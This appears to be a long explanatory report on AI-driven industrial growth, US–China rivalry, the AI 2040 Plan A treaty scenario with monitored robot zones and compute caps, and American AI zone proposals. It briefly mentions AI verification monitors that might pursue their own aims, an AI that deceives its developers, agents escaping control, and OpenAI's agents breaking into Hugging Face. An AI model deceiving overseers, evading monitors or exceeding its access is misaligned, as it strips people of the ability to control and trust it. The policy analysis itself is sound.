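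It is unclear how far regulation would slow growth. Forethought's outline of an interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, gives a doubling time of roughly a year "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". Heavy regulation could mean many things, but if that result holds under existing rules, waiving them would gain a country much less than the race argument assumes.

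If AI progress stalls, rivalry with China gives little reason to lift the rules. The Centre for Future Generations assumes such a stall in Plateau, one of its five scenarios. In Plateau, talk of an AI arms race has largely faded by early 2027 because policymakers and defense analysts no longer expect AI to provide a decisive military edge. The United States and China still invest in AI for cyber operations, but as one priority among many. The Centre supposed that a shortage of good data would slow progress by late 2026. That slowdown now looks doubtful, since Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI systems had begun producing original proofs on long-standing open problems.

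### The choice facing two governments

Even with fast growth, a government has to consider how its rival will respond. The table below gives illustrative payoffs. A country gains 3 points by pulling ahead and loses 3 by falling behind. A country that waives its rules also loses 1 point for the resulting pollution, injuries and weaker oversight.

| | China keeps its rules | China waives its rules |
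|---|---|---|
| **US keeps its rules** | US 0, China 0 | US −3, China +2 |
| **US waives its rules** | US +2, China −3 | US −1, China −1 |

The United States does better by waiving its rules whatever China does. If China keeps its rules, waiving gives the United States 2 instead of 0, and if China waives them, −1 instead of −3. China faces the same payoffs, so both waive and end up with −1 when they could have had 0. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Neither country gains on the other, and both lose the protections.

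Waiving the rules makes sense only if the lead is worth more than the protections. When industry doubles every 20 years, a six-month lead is worth almost nothing, so keeping the rules is the better choice whatever the other country does. The protections may also be worth far more than 1. If an AI that runs the zones might eventually turn on people everywhere, the harm from removing supervision could exceed any benefit from winning.

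The lead could also be worth less than it seems because it might provoke a war. Forethought points out that a state may feel pressure to strike first if it expects its rival to gain a decisive military technology.

The payoffs also assume that both countries grow at the same steady rate. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that their relative size stays constant in that case. But growth might accelerate as economies get bigger, because they can turn more of their output into robot labor. The larger economy would then grow faster, and its share would keep rising. A country that started ahead could gain from mutual waivers, while the smaller one would lose its protections and fall further behind.

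Trade complicates this because a country that trades freely also helps its partners grow. To outgrow everyone else, a country or group of allies would need to start with more than half of world output. According to Forethought, the United States and its allies together already have that share, but neither the United States nor China has it alone.

Countries that fall behind may be able to catch up by copying. Forethought treats this as the best objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest, because the leader has to discover new technologies while followers can buy the products and take them apart. Even if the United States led in AI, most of the world's factories and manual workers would be elsewhere. American AI companies would earn more if they directed factory workers in countries such as Germany than if they didn't, and many of the new robots would then be built there.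 Preventing this would take a large, coordinated government effort.

A country that holds back alone therefore loses only if growth is already fast and the assumptions behind the race argument also hold, including that the rival's lead becomes permanent before anyone can copy its methods. Refusing to waive the rules would be a serious mistake in that case, but might otherwise do little harm.

Both countries do better if they agree to hold back, provided each can check on the other. A cheater's advantage follows the same formula, with the time to detection in place of the delay. If industry doubles every year, a month of undetected cheating gives a 6 percent lead and three months gives 19 percent. Those gains may be too small to justify breaking the deal. But if industry doubled every month, a month of cheating would double the cheater's size relative to the other country. An agreement is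 therefore easier to enforce before growth becomes extremely fast.

Outsiders would also have to be able to observe whether each country was following the terms. Satellites can detect large factories and power plants, but not whether a safety inspector is doing her job. A treaty that limited the number of plants or their power supply would be easier to verify than one that required each country to keep its environmental and labor laws. It would also let the two governments keep regulating in very different ways.

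Forethought expects advanced AI to help with verification. For example, AI monitors might confirm that a factory obeyed a limit without revealing anything else about it. Negotiators would have to be sure that the monitors weren't pursuing their own aims, a problem that the treaty in the slowdown ending of AI 2027 is designed to solve.

Binder argues that even if the United States and China agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. The profits would be tempting, and he writes that "someone would say yes." The two large powers would at least have some time, because a country with one-hundredth of their industrial capacity would need between six and seven doublings to match them. That would take more than six years at Binder's pace, unless foreign suppliers sold it the machines. A deal that covered those suppliers would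 be much stronger than one between the two governments alone.

### Is China running the same race?

China's official plans emphasize using AI more than reaching superintelligence first. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented toward applications. In August 2025 the State Council issued its AI Plus plan, which aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A government that expected the first superintelligence to be decisive would probably give adoption rates less weight.

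Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that his company's goal was artificial superintelligence, and DeepSeek describes its aim as artificial general intelligence. According to *Special Compute Zones*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, the state-owned Bank of China committed $140 billion to AI infrastructure. That spending is consistent with either building such systems or putting AI in every factory, since both require many data centers.

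Putting AI into factories would help a country prepare for an industrial explosion even if its leaders had never heard the phrase, so a policy of adoption should not be mistaken for one of restraint. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to advanced AI and still become dominant in industry.

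China already has a long lead in industrial robots. It installed about 295,000 in 2024, 54 percent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association. American companies installed about 34,000. Most of these robots are fixed arms that repeat a programmed motion, so the figures don't show who could build the most capable general-purpose robots. But China has more experience putting robots to work, and more customers for robot manufacturers.

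China also generates far more electricity than the US. It produced about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, while Aschenbrenner puts American production at about 4,250. China added roughly 360 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity that year, although these plants produce much less than their full capacity on average. Power matters particularly because Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds that energy production is the tightest bottleneck on growth with current technology.

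These numbers support the worry behind the race argument, since China could expand faster if both countries had equally good AI. They give less support to lifting the rules. If the gap in robot installations is more than eightfold and both countries double their installations every year, the United States would need a head start of about three years to close it. A waiver that saved six months would reduce an eightfold gap to roughly sixfold.

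The United States has larger advantages elsewhere, especially in AI and the chips that run it. Washington already restricts China's access to advanced chips, and Forethought thinks extending such controls is the most likely way for a group of allies to outgrow authoritarian rivals. Export controls would preserve an American lead without exempting any American factory from the rules. But they might make China less willing to sign a treaty, and they delay China only if Chinese manufacturers can't make comparable chips.

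If American leaders expect to lose an industrial race with China, they have a strong reason to want limits on it. Chinese leaders have a reason to want limits on AI, since they are behind in it. Each country could plausibly agree to limits on the race it expects to win in exchange for limits on the one it expects to lose, though it would be hard to decide how to weigh data centers against robot factories.

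### The September 2026 dialogue

The two governments took a small step in that direction in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. They agreed on regular talks about AI and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. The White House said the talks would take place by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

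The two governments describe the talks somewhat differently. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says both leaders agreed to use that term, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, later referred to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

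Xi also called for AI to remain "always under human control". This statement is hard to reconcile with zones in which an AI does the planning, but it commits China to nothing that another country could check. Weeks earlier, Trump had asked American AI companies not to slow down, so that the United States could stay ahead of China. Before the summit he said that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. If he was right about China, neither leader came to the talks seeking a limit on AI development.

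The agenda is narrow as well. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Those dangers threaten both governments, so neither side has to give up an advantage to cooperate on them. Bessent's examples did not include limits on factories or power plants, which would be much harder to agree on.

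The dialogue is still useful evidence about the race argument, which tends to assume that no agreement is possible. An incident channel can help a government tell an accident from an attack, and officials who meet regularly may learn whether the other side would accept inspections. But such talks can go on for years while both countries keep building, and neither government has to accept a limit to attend.

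At the same summit, China agreed to buy at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, a small amount for a country of its size. But a government that thought its survival depended on outproducing China would probably hesitate to sell it fuel.

### Waiving rules before the growth arrives

The best case for lifting the rules early is that a government can't wait until the danger is obvious. Power plants and factories take years to build, and if Binder is right, the first countries to automate will already be pulling ahead when the growth appears in official statistics. A country that waived its rules unnecessarily would suffer some years of pollution and more dangerous workplaces, but one that waited too long might face a rival with four times its capacity to make weapons. Someone who thinks such growth is likely within a few years and doubts that China would honor an agreement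 has good reason to find this persuasive.

But the harm from an early waiver may be as hard to undo as the harm from a late one. Companies that had invested trillions under the lighter rules would fight to keep them, as they do in AI 2027 after the arms race has ended. An early American waiver would also give China evidence that the race had begun and a reason to respond in kind. And as long as ordinary industry takes decades to double, the United States would gain very little. The money and political effort might do more good if they went into turbines, transmission lines and chip controls, which would matter in a race whether or not the rules were waived.

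A government that takes both risks seriously could prepare without waiving anything yet. Congress could pass a law that would suspend certain rules in certain places only if a rival's robot output or power supply began doubling at a set rate, and would restore the rules after a fixed period. Builders could complete their environmental reviews in advance so that construction could start as soon as the conditions were met. China would also know the conditions, which might discourage it from meeting them. Much would depend on who measured the rival's output. A president who wanted the waiver could press intelligence agencies for a high estimate, and by then the agencies might be relying on AI systems to produce it.

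## AI 2040: Plan A: zones used to limit and monitor industry

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, has six authors, including four of the five who wrote *AI 2027*. They describe the scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Like *AI 2027*, it has special economic zones full of robots, but governments create these zones to slow and monitor the robot economy.

Thomas Larsen led the project, and the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo as the other authors. *AI 2040: Plan A* assumes that the American government follows its recommendations, while China and everyone else follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The story therefore tests whether the plan would hold together if a president chose it, and is not evidence that one would.

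### The deal that the zones depend on

In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise arrive, to 2040. China signs because it shares the American fear of losing control of AI and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. In the plan outlined in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centers that the other side's auditors can enter. Larsen and his colleagues estimate that the search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. In an August 2026 Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo said that auditors from several countries would make sure companies log and publish all their research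 and training, while customers' conversations with the AIs would stay as private as they are now.

Under the deal, AI keeps improving at a pace the governments set. Around 2035 they stop development at roughly the level of the best human experts and spend the following years making AI trustworthy. But even AIs well below that level can already run factories, so the treaty needs rules for industry as well as data centers.

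### Why the plan puts industry inside a boundary

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed author this time, illustrates the worry with an example. If the American economy grew 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy 100 percent, then after ten years the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than at the start. The United States could then crush China, even though neither country had broken any rule about chips. He also worries that someone could use the technology behind new medicines to make biological weapons.

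The countries in the deal, which the scenario calls the Consortium, therefore agree to allow AI-enabled industry only inside special economic zones. They monitor the zones much as they monitor the data centers, and they limit growth in robot and chip production to a factor of four a year.

The zones in "AI 2040: Plan A" are a response to the same fear as those in AI 2027, that a rival will use its factories to build an army. In AI 2027 each government responds by building faster, while in Plan A each lets the other inspect its industry. The zone boundary makes inspection much easier because any AI-run factory outside it is a violation, whatever it makes and however few robots it has. Without a boundary, inspectors would have to search every car plant and warehouse in the country and judge how much of the work the AI was doing.

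The zones still fit UNCTAD's definition in one respect, because different rules apply inside them, but for companies those rules are mostly stricter. A firm that wants to use AI to run a factory has to do so in a zone, accept foreign monitors and stay within a production limit. Alexander adds that the zones benefit everyone else by keeping 200-story assembly plants away from their houses.

The boundary also serves to deter cheating. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the note on the industrial explosion, points out that the plan places each country's chip factories and robots where the other could easily destroy them. If one country broke the deal, the other could destroy the factories and robots the cheater would use to win. A government would need to be very confident in the treaty before putting its best factories there.

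### How fast industry grows under the cap

The limit sounds strict only next to what the scenario expects without it. Peter McCluskey, an investor, quotes the central figures in his review, Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026). In 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalent chips. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit for AI computing power.) If the cap then rose fourfold each year, it would look like this:

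| Year | US robots | US chips (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 80 million | 5 billion |
| 2033 | 320 million | 20 billion |
| 2034 | 1.28 billion | 80 billion |
| 2035 | 5.12 billion | 320 billion |

By 2033 there would be nearly one robot for every American, and by 2034 between three and four. If these figures are for annual US production rather than all robots in use, the totals would be higher. For comparison, American companies installed about 34,000 industrial robots in 2024.

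The later rows for chips are upper limits that the scenario does not reach. According to a supplement that Davidson quotes, the world's stock of computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by between 26 and 100 percent a year from 2034 to 2040.

Kokotajlo told Frazier that countries would also want to limit the growth of their whole economies, perhaps to "only one doubling per year". According to McCluskey, American output in the scenario grows by a little over 80 percent a year from 2033 through 2039. Seven years at that rate would make the economy about 60 times larger. McCluskey thinks growth of 30 to 60 percent a year is more likely, and expects governments to adopt weaker limits than these.

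A factor of four a year means doubling every six months. Binder and, separately, Davidson and Hadshar estimated that automated industry as a whole might double about once a year, so if they are right, the economy could never grow fast enough to hit such a cap. The cap therefore matters only to the extent that robots and chips grow much faster than the rest of the economy. They plausibly could for a few years, because they are a small part of the economy and companies can invest heavily in them.

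If capacity doubled every six months, a country that secretly got one month ahead of its quota would have 12 percent more capacity than allowed, and one that got three months ahead would have 41 percent more. Annual inspections would be too infrequent, so monitors would have to be in the zones all the time, as they are in the data centers.

### How the permits work

In the scenario, each government limits production by issuing permits up to its country's cap, and companies trade them. Antoine Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, describes the governments auctioning the permits and paying every citizen a dividend from the proceeds. Companies that can earn the most from a robot outbid the others, so the government does not have to decide which factories get robots.

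In Plan A, a permit for one robot costs roughly $200,000 in 2032. Davidson and Hadshar's $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months. Adding the permit raises the total cost to $300,000 and the payback time to 15 months, which is still an excellent investment. McCluskey would have expected a higher permit price, and on this arithmetic he seems right, unless competition among tens of millions of robots had already reduced what each could earn.

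If the American government sold all 80 million permits at that price, it would raise $16 trillion, or roughly $46,000 for each of about 350 million people. McCluskey reports a dividend of $45,000 in 2032, which is close, although chip permits would presumably raise money too. Alexander instead has the dividend starting at $25,000 in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035 after adjusting for falling prices. The amounts are very speculative, but the dividend gives voters a reason to support the cap, which a plain limit on growth would not.

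An expensive permit would also encourage smuggling, because anyone who builds a robot without one saves two-thirds of the cost. Governments would therefore have to watch their own companies as well as each other.

### Disputes over what to count

McCluskey largely endorses the plan but thinks the robot cap will be the hardest part to negotiate. He sees no obvious formula that both governments would accept. The United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already has, because China has far more. A limit per person would reduce China's lead without ending it, since China has about four times as many people as the United States and installed nearly nine times as many industrial robots in 2024.

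He also expects serious disputes over what counts as a robot. AI 2027, for instance, includes autonomous vehicles. If the treaty counted only humanoids, a country could build other kinds without limit. If it counted everything with a motor and some software, inspectors would have to count elevators. Capping each zone's power supply would avoid some of these disputes, because electricity is easy to measure, but it would favor the country with more efficient machines.

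McCluskey says only that he is unsure what to make of the geographical limit. Alexander's case for monitoring and Davidson's account of the rival's ability to strike both give reasons for it. But those reasons favor different sites, since monitors want zones that are easy to watch for years, while a government that expects an attack wants its industry somewhere it can defend.

McCluskey suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement and negotiating a cap a year or two later. He argues that robots matter to the treaty mainly because they could quickly rebuild chip factories after a breakdown, and that this danger is small at first. But his median forecast for a large shock to employment without regulation is 2031, so a cap in 2032 would be late for American workers. He predicts American pressure for something like a cap before then, with less pressure on the Chinese government to match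 it, and is unsure whether an international cap is worth pursuing.

Kokotajlo is more hopeful about countries acting alone first. He told Frazier that he may regret writing a story in which nothing important happens until the deal with China, because he now thinks a deal would be more likely if the United States had already adopted a good version of the rules at home. For robots, that would mean American zones with permits and monitors before any Chinese ones, a step no government would take if the race argument is right.

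### What happens if the deal breaks down

Davidson objects that the plan stops progress in AI software while the world keeps building more computers. He compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. He estimates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He uses the team's estimate that ten times as much computing power would make a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, a process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks, and in 2040 it would take less than a day. Kokotajlo gave Frazier a lower guess, a factor of three for each tenfold increase, but agreed that even this would be frightening.

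AI 2040: Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction." The United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia, and China builds its own in Canada, so that each side could easily seize or destroy the other's. Both governments can also use kill switches at the sites. Kokotajlo calls this arrangement a fail-safe. He says that countries afraid of a rival's superintelligence might fire missiles at its data centers anyway, and that a prearranged way to remove them is less likely to start a world war.

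Davidson doubts that a government would go through with it. Nuclear deterrence works because each side is afraid to strike first, but here the same fear would stop China from punishing an American violation, since China would lose its own data centers in return. Destroying the data centers would also not be enough, because billions of robots could soon build new chip factories and fill new data centers. The victim of cheating would have to destroy the zones too, and by then they would contain most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against this.

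Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, points to the destruction mechanism as part of Plan A's answer to Davidson. The mechanism helps only if governments would use it, which Davidson disputes. He suggests letting reliable AI systems carry out the strikes without human approval. This might make the threat credible, but it would give an AI the power to wreck an economy as a safeguard against AI.

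How much this matters depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Davidson says that if an uncontrolled race would almost certainly end in extinction, making it faster adds little risk. But if the risk would otherwise be around 10 percent, because a shortage of computing power would prevent a runaway, the plan could make things much worse. McCluskey questions whether speed is the main danger. He expects people to know more each year about how to make AI safe, so a fast race in 2035 might start from a better position than a slow one in 2030.

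Davidson leans toward the reverse policy, in which countries ban new chip factories and data centers and allow software to improve slowly. Governments could later permit more hardware, but would find it very hard to remove hardware already built. However, software is easier to steal and hide than hardware, and large models that reason in readable text may be safer than small ones that do not. He is unsure which approach is better. Fewer chips would also mean less AI labor to run an industrial boom, so there might be much less to monitor in the zones.

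### Whether anyone would agree to it

The team expects AI to dominate the 2028 presidential election. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this assumed too much, because politicians would first have to accept that AI and rivalry with China are a single problem. If they did, he argued, they would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to bargain over them, and the Defense Production Act might let them. A takeover would also undercut the permit market, which depends on private companies bidding against each other.

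According to Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that talking so much about the race with China reinforces a harmful idea, since nobody wins a race to build something that nobody can control. Kokotajlo conceded to Frazier that Ngo might be right, but said the team used the language of the race because policymakers in Washington already think that way.

In the same conversation, Frazier said that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Kokotajlo had raised his odds of Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and lowered his odds of an unrestrained race from 30 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo was also encouraged by a petition in which a thousand employees of AI companies said the government should be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other governments. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing his interview for 80,000 Hours, give a range of 5 to 20 percent for Plan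 A or something like it, and about a 15 percent chance of catastrophe even if it happens.

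## American proposals for AI zones: OpenAI and Special Compute Zones

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, companies get a place to build AI-run factories and accept foreign monitors in return. Two real proposals to the US government are milder. Data center developers would get permits faster in return for sharing computing power with universities or protecting their AI systems better against spies, and human managers would still do the planning.

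### OpenAI's AI Economic Zones

The phrase "AI Economic Zones" comes from a four-page infrastructure blueprint, dated November 13, by OpenAI (2024), the company behind ChatGPT. According to Data Center Dynamics, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, discussed it at a seminar held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

Under OpenAI's proposal, state and federal governments would jointly create AI zones that give states incentives to approve projects faster. OpenAI did not specify the incentives. Its example projects are solar arrays, wind farms and closed nuclear reactors that could reopen, so the zones would mainly supply power. A state that subsidized a project could require the developer to set aside some of the new computing power for public universities. Kansas, for instance, might get a center for applying AI to farming.

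In this version, states would issue the same permits sooner, and no rules would be waived. Each state could decide whether to take part and what to ask for.

OpenAI expanded its proposal over the next four months. *AI in America* (OpenAI, 2025), published in January, adds local governments and industry to the parties that would create the zones. It would also require AI companies to share computing power with public universities, which had previously been a condition that states could attach to subsidies. In March, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House science office its suggestions for a national AI plan, adding requests for tax incentives in the zones and new categorical exclusions from NEPA, "such as a national security waiver".

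OpenAI's phrase combines a categorical exclusion with a national security waiver, which are different things. A nuclear reactor could hardly qualify for a categorical exclusion, because it might do significant harm, while a national security waiver would skip the review regardless of harm. OpenAI didn't name the agency that would grant the waiver or the law that would allow it, and it didn't attach any security obligations to it. Its only justification was the global competition for AI leadership.

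OpenAI's version of the race argument is largely about investment. In its blueprint, OpenAI estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure, and said the money would flow to China-backed projects if American-backed ones didn't attract it. This argument supports American backing more than it supports American sites. In the same document, OpenAI suggested working with the United Arab Emirates and its neighbors to establish data centers there, which would also keep the money from China without a zone in the United States.

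OpenAI's electricity figures support the case for the zones more directly, if permits are the bottleneck. The blueprint noted that China had 23 nuclear plants under construction, while the United States had only a handful. In a September 2025 sequel, *Electrons Are Destiny*, OpenAI calculated that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about a third of total US capacity.

### Who gains from OpenAI's zones

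One objection is that OpenAI was asking for public help with its own business. Maginative's *AI in America* notes that the fast permits and public funding would go to zones for AI companies, including OpenAI, and argues in its headline that the plan needs "a promise to match its ask".

OpenAI says communities would get jobs, training and computing power. Goetzel, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, thinks they could benefit from such a deal because the companies are in a hurry. But he cites 2017 estimates from a US Chamber of Commerce center that a large data center supports 1,688 local jobs during 18 to 24 months of construction and only 157 afterwards. AI data centers have since become much larger, so the totals are out of date, but the number of jobs probably still drops sharply after construction. He also warns that the sites strain local power grids and that a community could tie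 itself to OpenAI before anyone knows which AI company will win. OpenAI has never set the share of computing power that universities would receive.

Smaller AI companies could lose out too. *Star-Spangled AI*, a response to OpenAI by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, supports zones if governments target them properly. It recommends that the Trump administration keep President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, which reserved room for small and medium-sized AI businesses.

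OpenAI separately proposed that companies could volunteer to work with federal agencies on testing their models for national security risks, and in return would not have to follow state laws on the same risks. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the states by March 2025. It argued that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, which would help China. It conceded that Congress would have to pass a law to override state laws.

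This proposal could be criticized as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that bind them. The companies would help define the tests, and OpenAI's letter doesn't make the relief depend on the results. OpenAI argues that only the federal government has the classified intelligence needed to judge these risks. That is a good reason for federal agencies to run the tests, but not for making participation voluntary.

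### The legal route to Special Compute Zones

IFP published a much more detailed plan in early 2025, as the last part of a series by Tim Fist and Arnab Datta. Frazier, Fist and colleagues (2025) discussed the finished series on a March 4 podcast. Fist also wrote a short version, *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, on rebuilding.tech, which is undated but refers to Biden's order.

A Special Compute Zone would be a region where developers could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest cluster at the time. Anthropic, which would also benefit from easier permits, expected the most advanced training to need 5-gigawatt data centers in 2028. Because training doesn't have to happen near customers, the government could choose places with spare land or existing power connections. IFP suggests federal land, sites with nuclear plants or retiring coal plants,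 and areas suited to geothermal energy.

The government would also lend money for new kinds of power plants, since private investors avoid technologies whose costs they can't predict. In one of IFP's examples, a group of Utah utilities dropped a deal for small nuclear reactors after the proposed power price rose by half.

Fist and Datta wanted the president to appoint an "AI data center czar" and act without waiting for Congress, mostly under the Defense Production Act and existing environmental law.

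| Legal power | What the government would do with it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Make suppliers fill data center orders for turbines and transformers first | Covers orders the president deems essential to national defense |
| Defense Production Act, Title III | Lend "without regard to the limitations of existing law", which might allow it to waive NEPA and override state and local zoning | Projects under the act have so far gone through NEPA review, as federal regulations require |
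| NEPA emergency provision | Replace the usual review with a special one | The agency must consult the White House environmental council |
| Endangered Species Act, Section 7(j) | Exempt a project from the species rules | The secretary of defense must find it necessary for national security |
| New categorical exclusions | Release loan money for design and site testing before a full review | The Clean Water Act and similar laws still apply |

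The emergency provision comes from the government-wide NEPA regulations, which no longer apply.

The Title III clause is the part of this plan closest to the waiver in AI 2027, but it applies to federal lending, and a federal loan could itself trigger NEPA review of a private project. The clause would therefore matter most for projects on federal land and for power plants that private lenders won't finance. None of these powers, as IFP would use them, would affect wage or workplace safety law.

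Under Title I, the government could move a data center to the front of the line for gas turbines, but another buyer, perhaps a utility, would then wait longer. According to IFP, GE Vernova, the largest maker, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030.

In *Compute in America*, a talk given that May, Datta (2025) put more weight on lawsuits. He said the key barrier was delay caused by the risk of litigation, citing the Cardinal-Hickory transmission line, whose approval took a decade. Waivers could shorten such delays, but not the wait for turbines.

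### Security duties in return for permits

In return, developers would have to defend their data centers against hackers working for a state such as China. Fist and Datta argue that companies won't do this on their own, because each is racing the others and strong security would slow it down. If every company that wanted a fast permit had to provide the same protections, none would fall behind by doing so.

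Companies would probably accept expensive security rules in exchange for faster power, because delays cost them so much. IFP estimates that a data center costs about $45,000 to build per Nvidia H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life. Electricity costs only about $550 per chip per year. Leaving a chip idle for six months while waiting for power would therefore waste about $5,600, roughly what its electricity costs over ten years.

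The rules would cover equipment suppliers, staff, hardware and networks. IFP lists seven existing government standards as a baseline, including the certification for defense contractors who hold sensitive information, but says these standards would not stop the most sophisticated attackers. Government agencies would help strengthen security by screening staff, tracking shipments and staging test attacks on the data centers.

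The permits could be ready before the security rules were. IFP points to the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chip factories and lets the Commerce Department take money back from companies that break its conditions. A federal lender could do the same, but it couldn't reverse the environmental damage from a project that had skipped review. The czar would also have conflicting duties, since enforcing the security rules might delay the clusters he was appointed to speed up.

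IFP also suggests using NEPA's protections for classified projects to keep environmental reviews confidential, which would give opponents less to base a lawsuit on. Confidential reviews would reveal less about the site to both foreign spies and people living nearby, and similar secrecy fed rumors at Oak Ridge.

The security rules protect AI systems from theft, but they do not protect residents from pollution or address the main danger in AI 2027, an AI that deceives its own developers.

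### Whether local people would have a say

OpenAI's original zones need the states' agreement, but IFP counts limited local control as an advantage of federal land. In his short version, Fist argues that concentrating on a few places means fewer parties need to coordinate. This argument about speed gives the people left out no reason to accept the result.

Special compute zones may well meet opposition. Goetzel reports that lawmakers in Virginia, which has the country's largest concentration of data centers, proposed several bills to pause construction. IFP's better answer to objections is that a project with a categorical exclusion must still obey the substantive environmental laws. But its plan also includes an exemption from the endangered species rules and a clause that might override local zoning, so the remaining protection would depend on which powers the president used.

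### Freedom cities

The campaign for "freedom cities" began separately from either proposal. In March 2023 Donald Trump, then running for president, proposed up to ten new cities on federal land. *Freedom Cities* (Lutter, 2025), a paper for the Charter Cities Institute, proposes using quickly licensed nuclear reactors to supply cheap power that would attract data centers, AI clusters and heavy manufacturing. Lutter projects $94 billion to $99 billion in investment, but $50 billion of that is for housing and at most $10 billion is for other manufacturing and services.

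Lutter asks Congress to waive NEPA in the cities, override local zoning and let agency heads waive or speed up some of their own rules. Private landowners could opt in, and towns could vote to join. He also proposes one-year deadlines for environmental review, so it isn't clear whether he wants to eliminate it or shorten it.

Tom W. Bell, a law professor at Chapman University, drafted a Freedom Cities Act, according to Richards (2025), who writes for a Colorado activist newspaper that strongly opposes the idea. Richards quotes provisions that would override state law and let the federal government waive or modify a list of federal laws. The list includes NEPA and the Endangered Species Act, as well as the laws on workplace safety, the minimum wage and prevailing wages on federal construction. Developers could qualify partly by promising innovation in fields such as data centers and advanced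 manufacturing.

Dwell's *“Freedom Cities” Won’t Solve the Housing Crisis* quotes similar wording about the waivers. It adds that a board of officials from the Commerce, Treasury and Interior departments would approve the cities and decide which rules to enforce, and that residents couldn't vote in state elections. The board could keep worker protections, but the draft is closer to the "zero red tape" that Kokotajlo described than anything from OpenAI or IFP.

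Supporters often cite Shenzhen. Palladium's *Build the Presidio Freedom City* credits Shenzhen's success to local officials who had wide latitude to experiment without direction from Beijing. The draft act would instead move the equivalent power from the states to a federal board.

Randi Spivak of the Center for Biological Diversity told Bloomberg Law that the public is overwhelmingly against selling off federal land wholesale. Senator Mike Lee of Utah tried to add a sale of federal land to Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill, but the final bill did not include it. Gizmodo, which links the provision to freedom cities, reported that it covered 1.2 million acres and angered some Trump supporters.

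Investors also have reason for caution. According to heise online's *Unregulated tech tests*, one Honduran government gave special status to Próspera, a private city whose chief of staff has worked with the American campaign. Próspera then had to fight the next government, which considered that status illegal.

### What became of the proposals

No federal law appears to have created an AI Economic Zone, a Special Compute Zone or a freedom city by late 2026. In June 2025, OpenAI said it had reviewed hundreds of proposed sites in more than 20 states for Stargate, its $500 billion data center program, and was already building on nearly 1,000 acres in Abilene, Texas (OpenAI, 2025). With so many sites on offer, it could seek good terms from individual states without a federal zone.

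Congress also considered exempting data centers everywhere from key environmental laws, which would have made zones less necessary. *How We Rallied a Big Coalition to Stop a Shady Data Center Bill*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, describes the bill, the Protect American AI Act, which the group says it and its allies stopped.

The White House adopted some of the same ideas through executive orders. Biden's Executive Order 14141 offered federal land, but Fist and Datta thought it did too little about permits and security, and they wanted Trump to improve on it. They discussed the order in ChinaTalk's *Energy* with Ben Della Rocca, who had helped write it. Trump's Executive Order 14318, issued in July 2025, focused on speeding up permits.

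Special Compute Zones still have supporters. An article in C3 Newsmag calls for them on Energy Department land, where the department could override other authorities on siting and permits. It also proposes that the government pay developers for reaching power targets on schedule and put speed ahead of every other priority.

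## Executive Orders 14141 and 14318: from lease conditions to faster permits

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. President Trump revoked it on July 23 by signing Executive Order 14318. Both orders open federal land to AI data centers and tell agencies to process their permits quickly. Trump's order drops the long list of conditions that Biden's attached to the land and offers faster permitting to many more projects, including factories that supply data centers.

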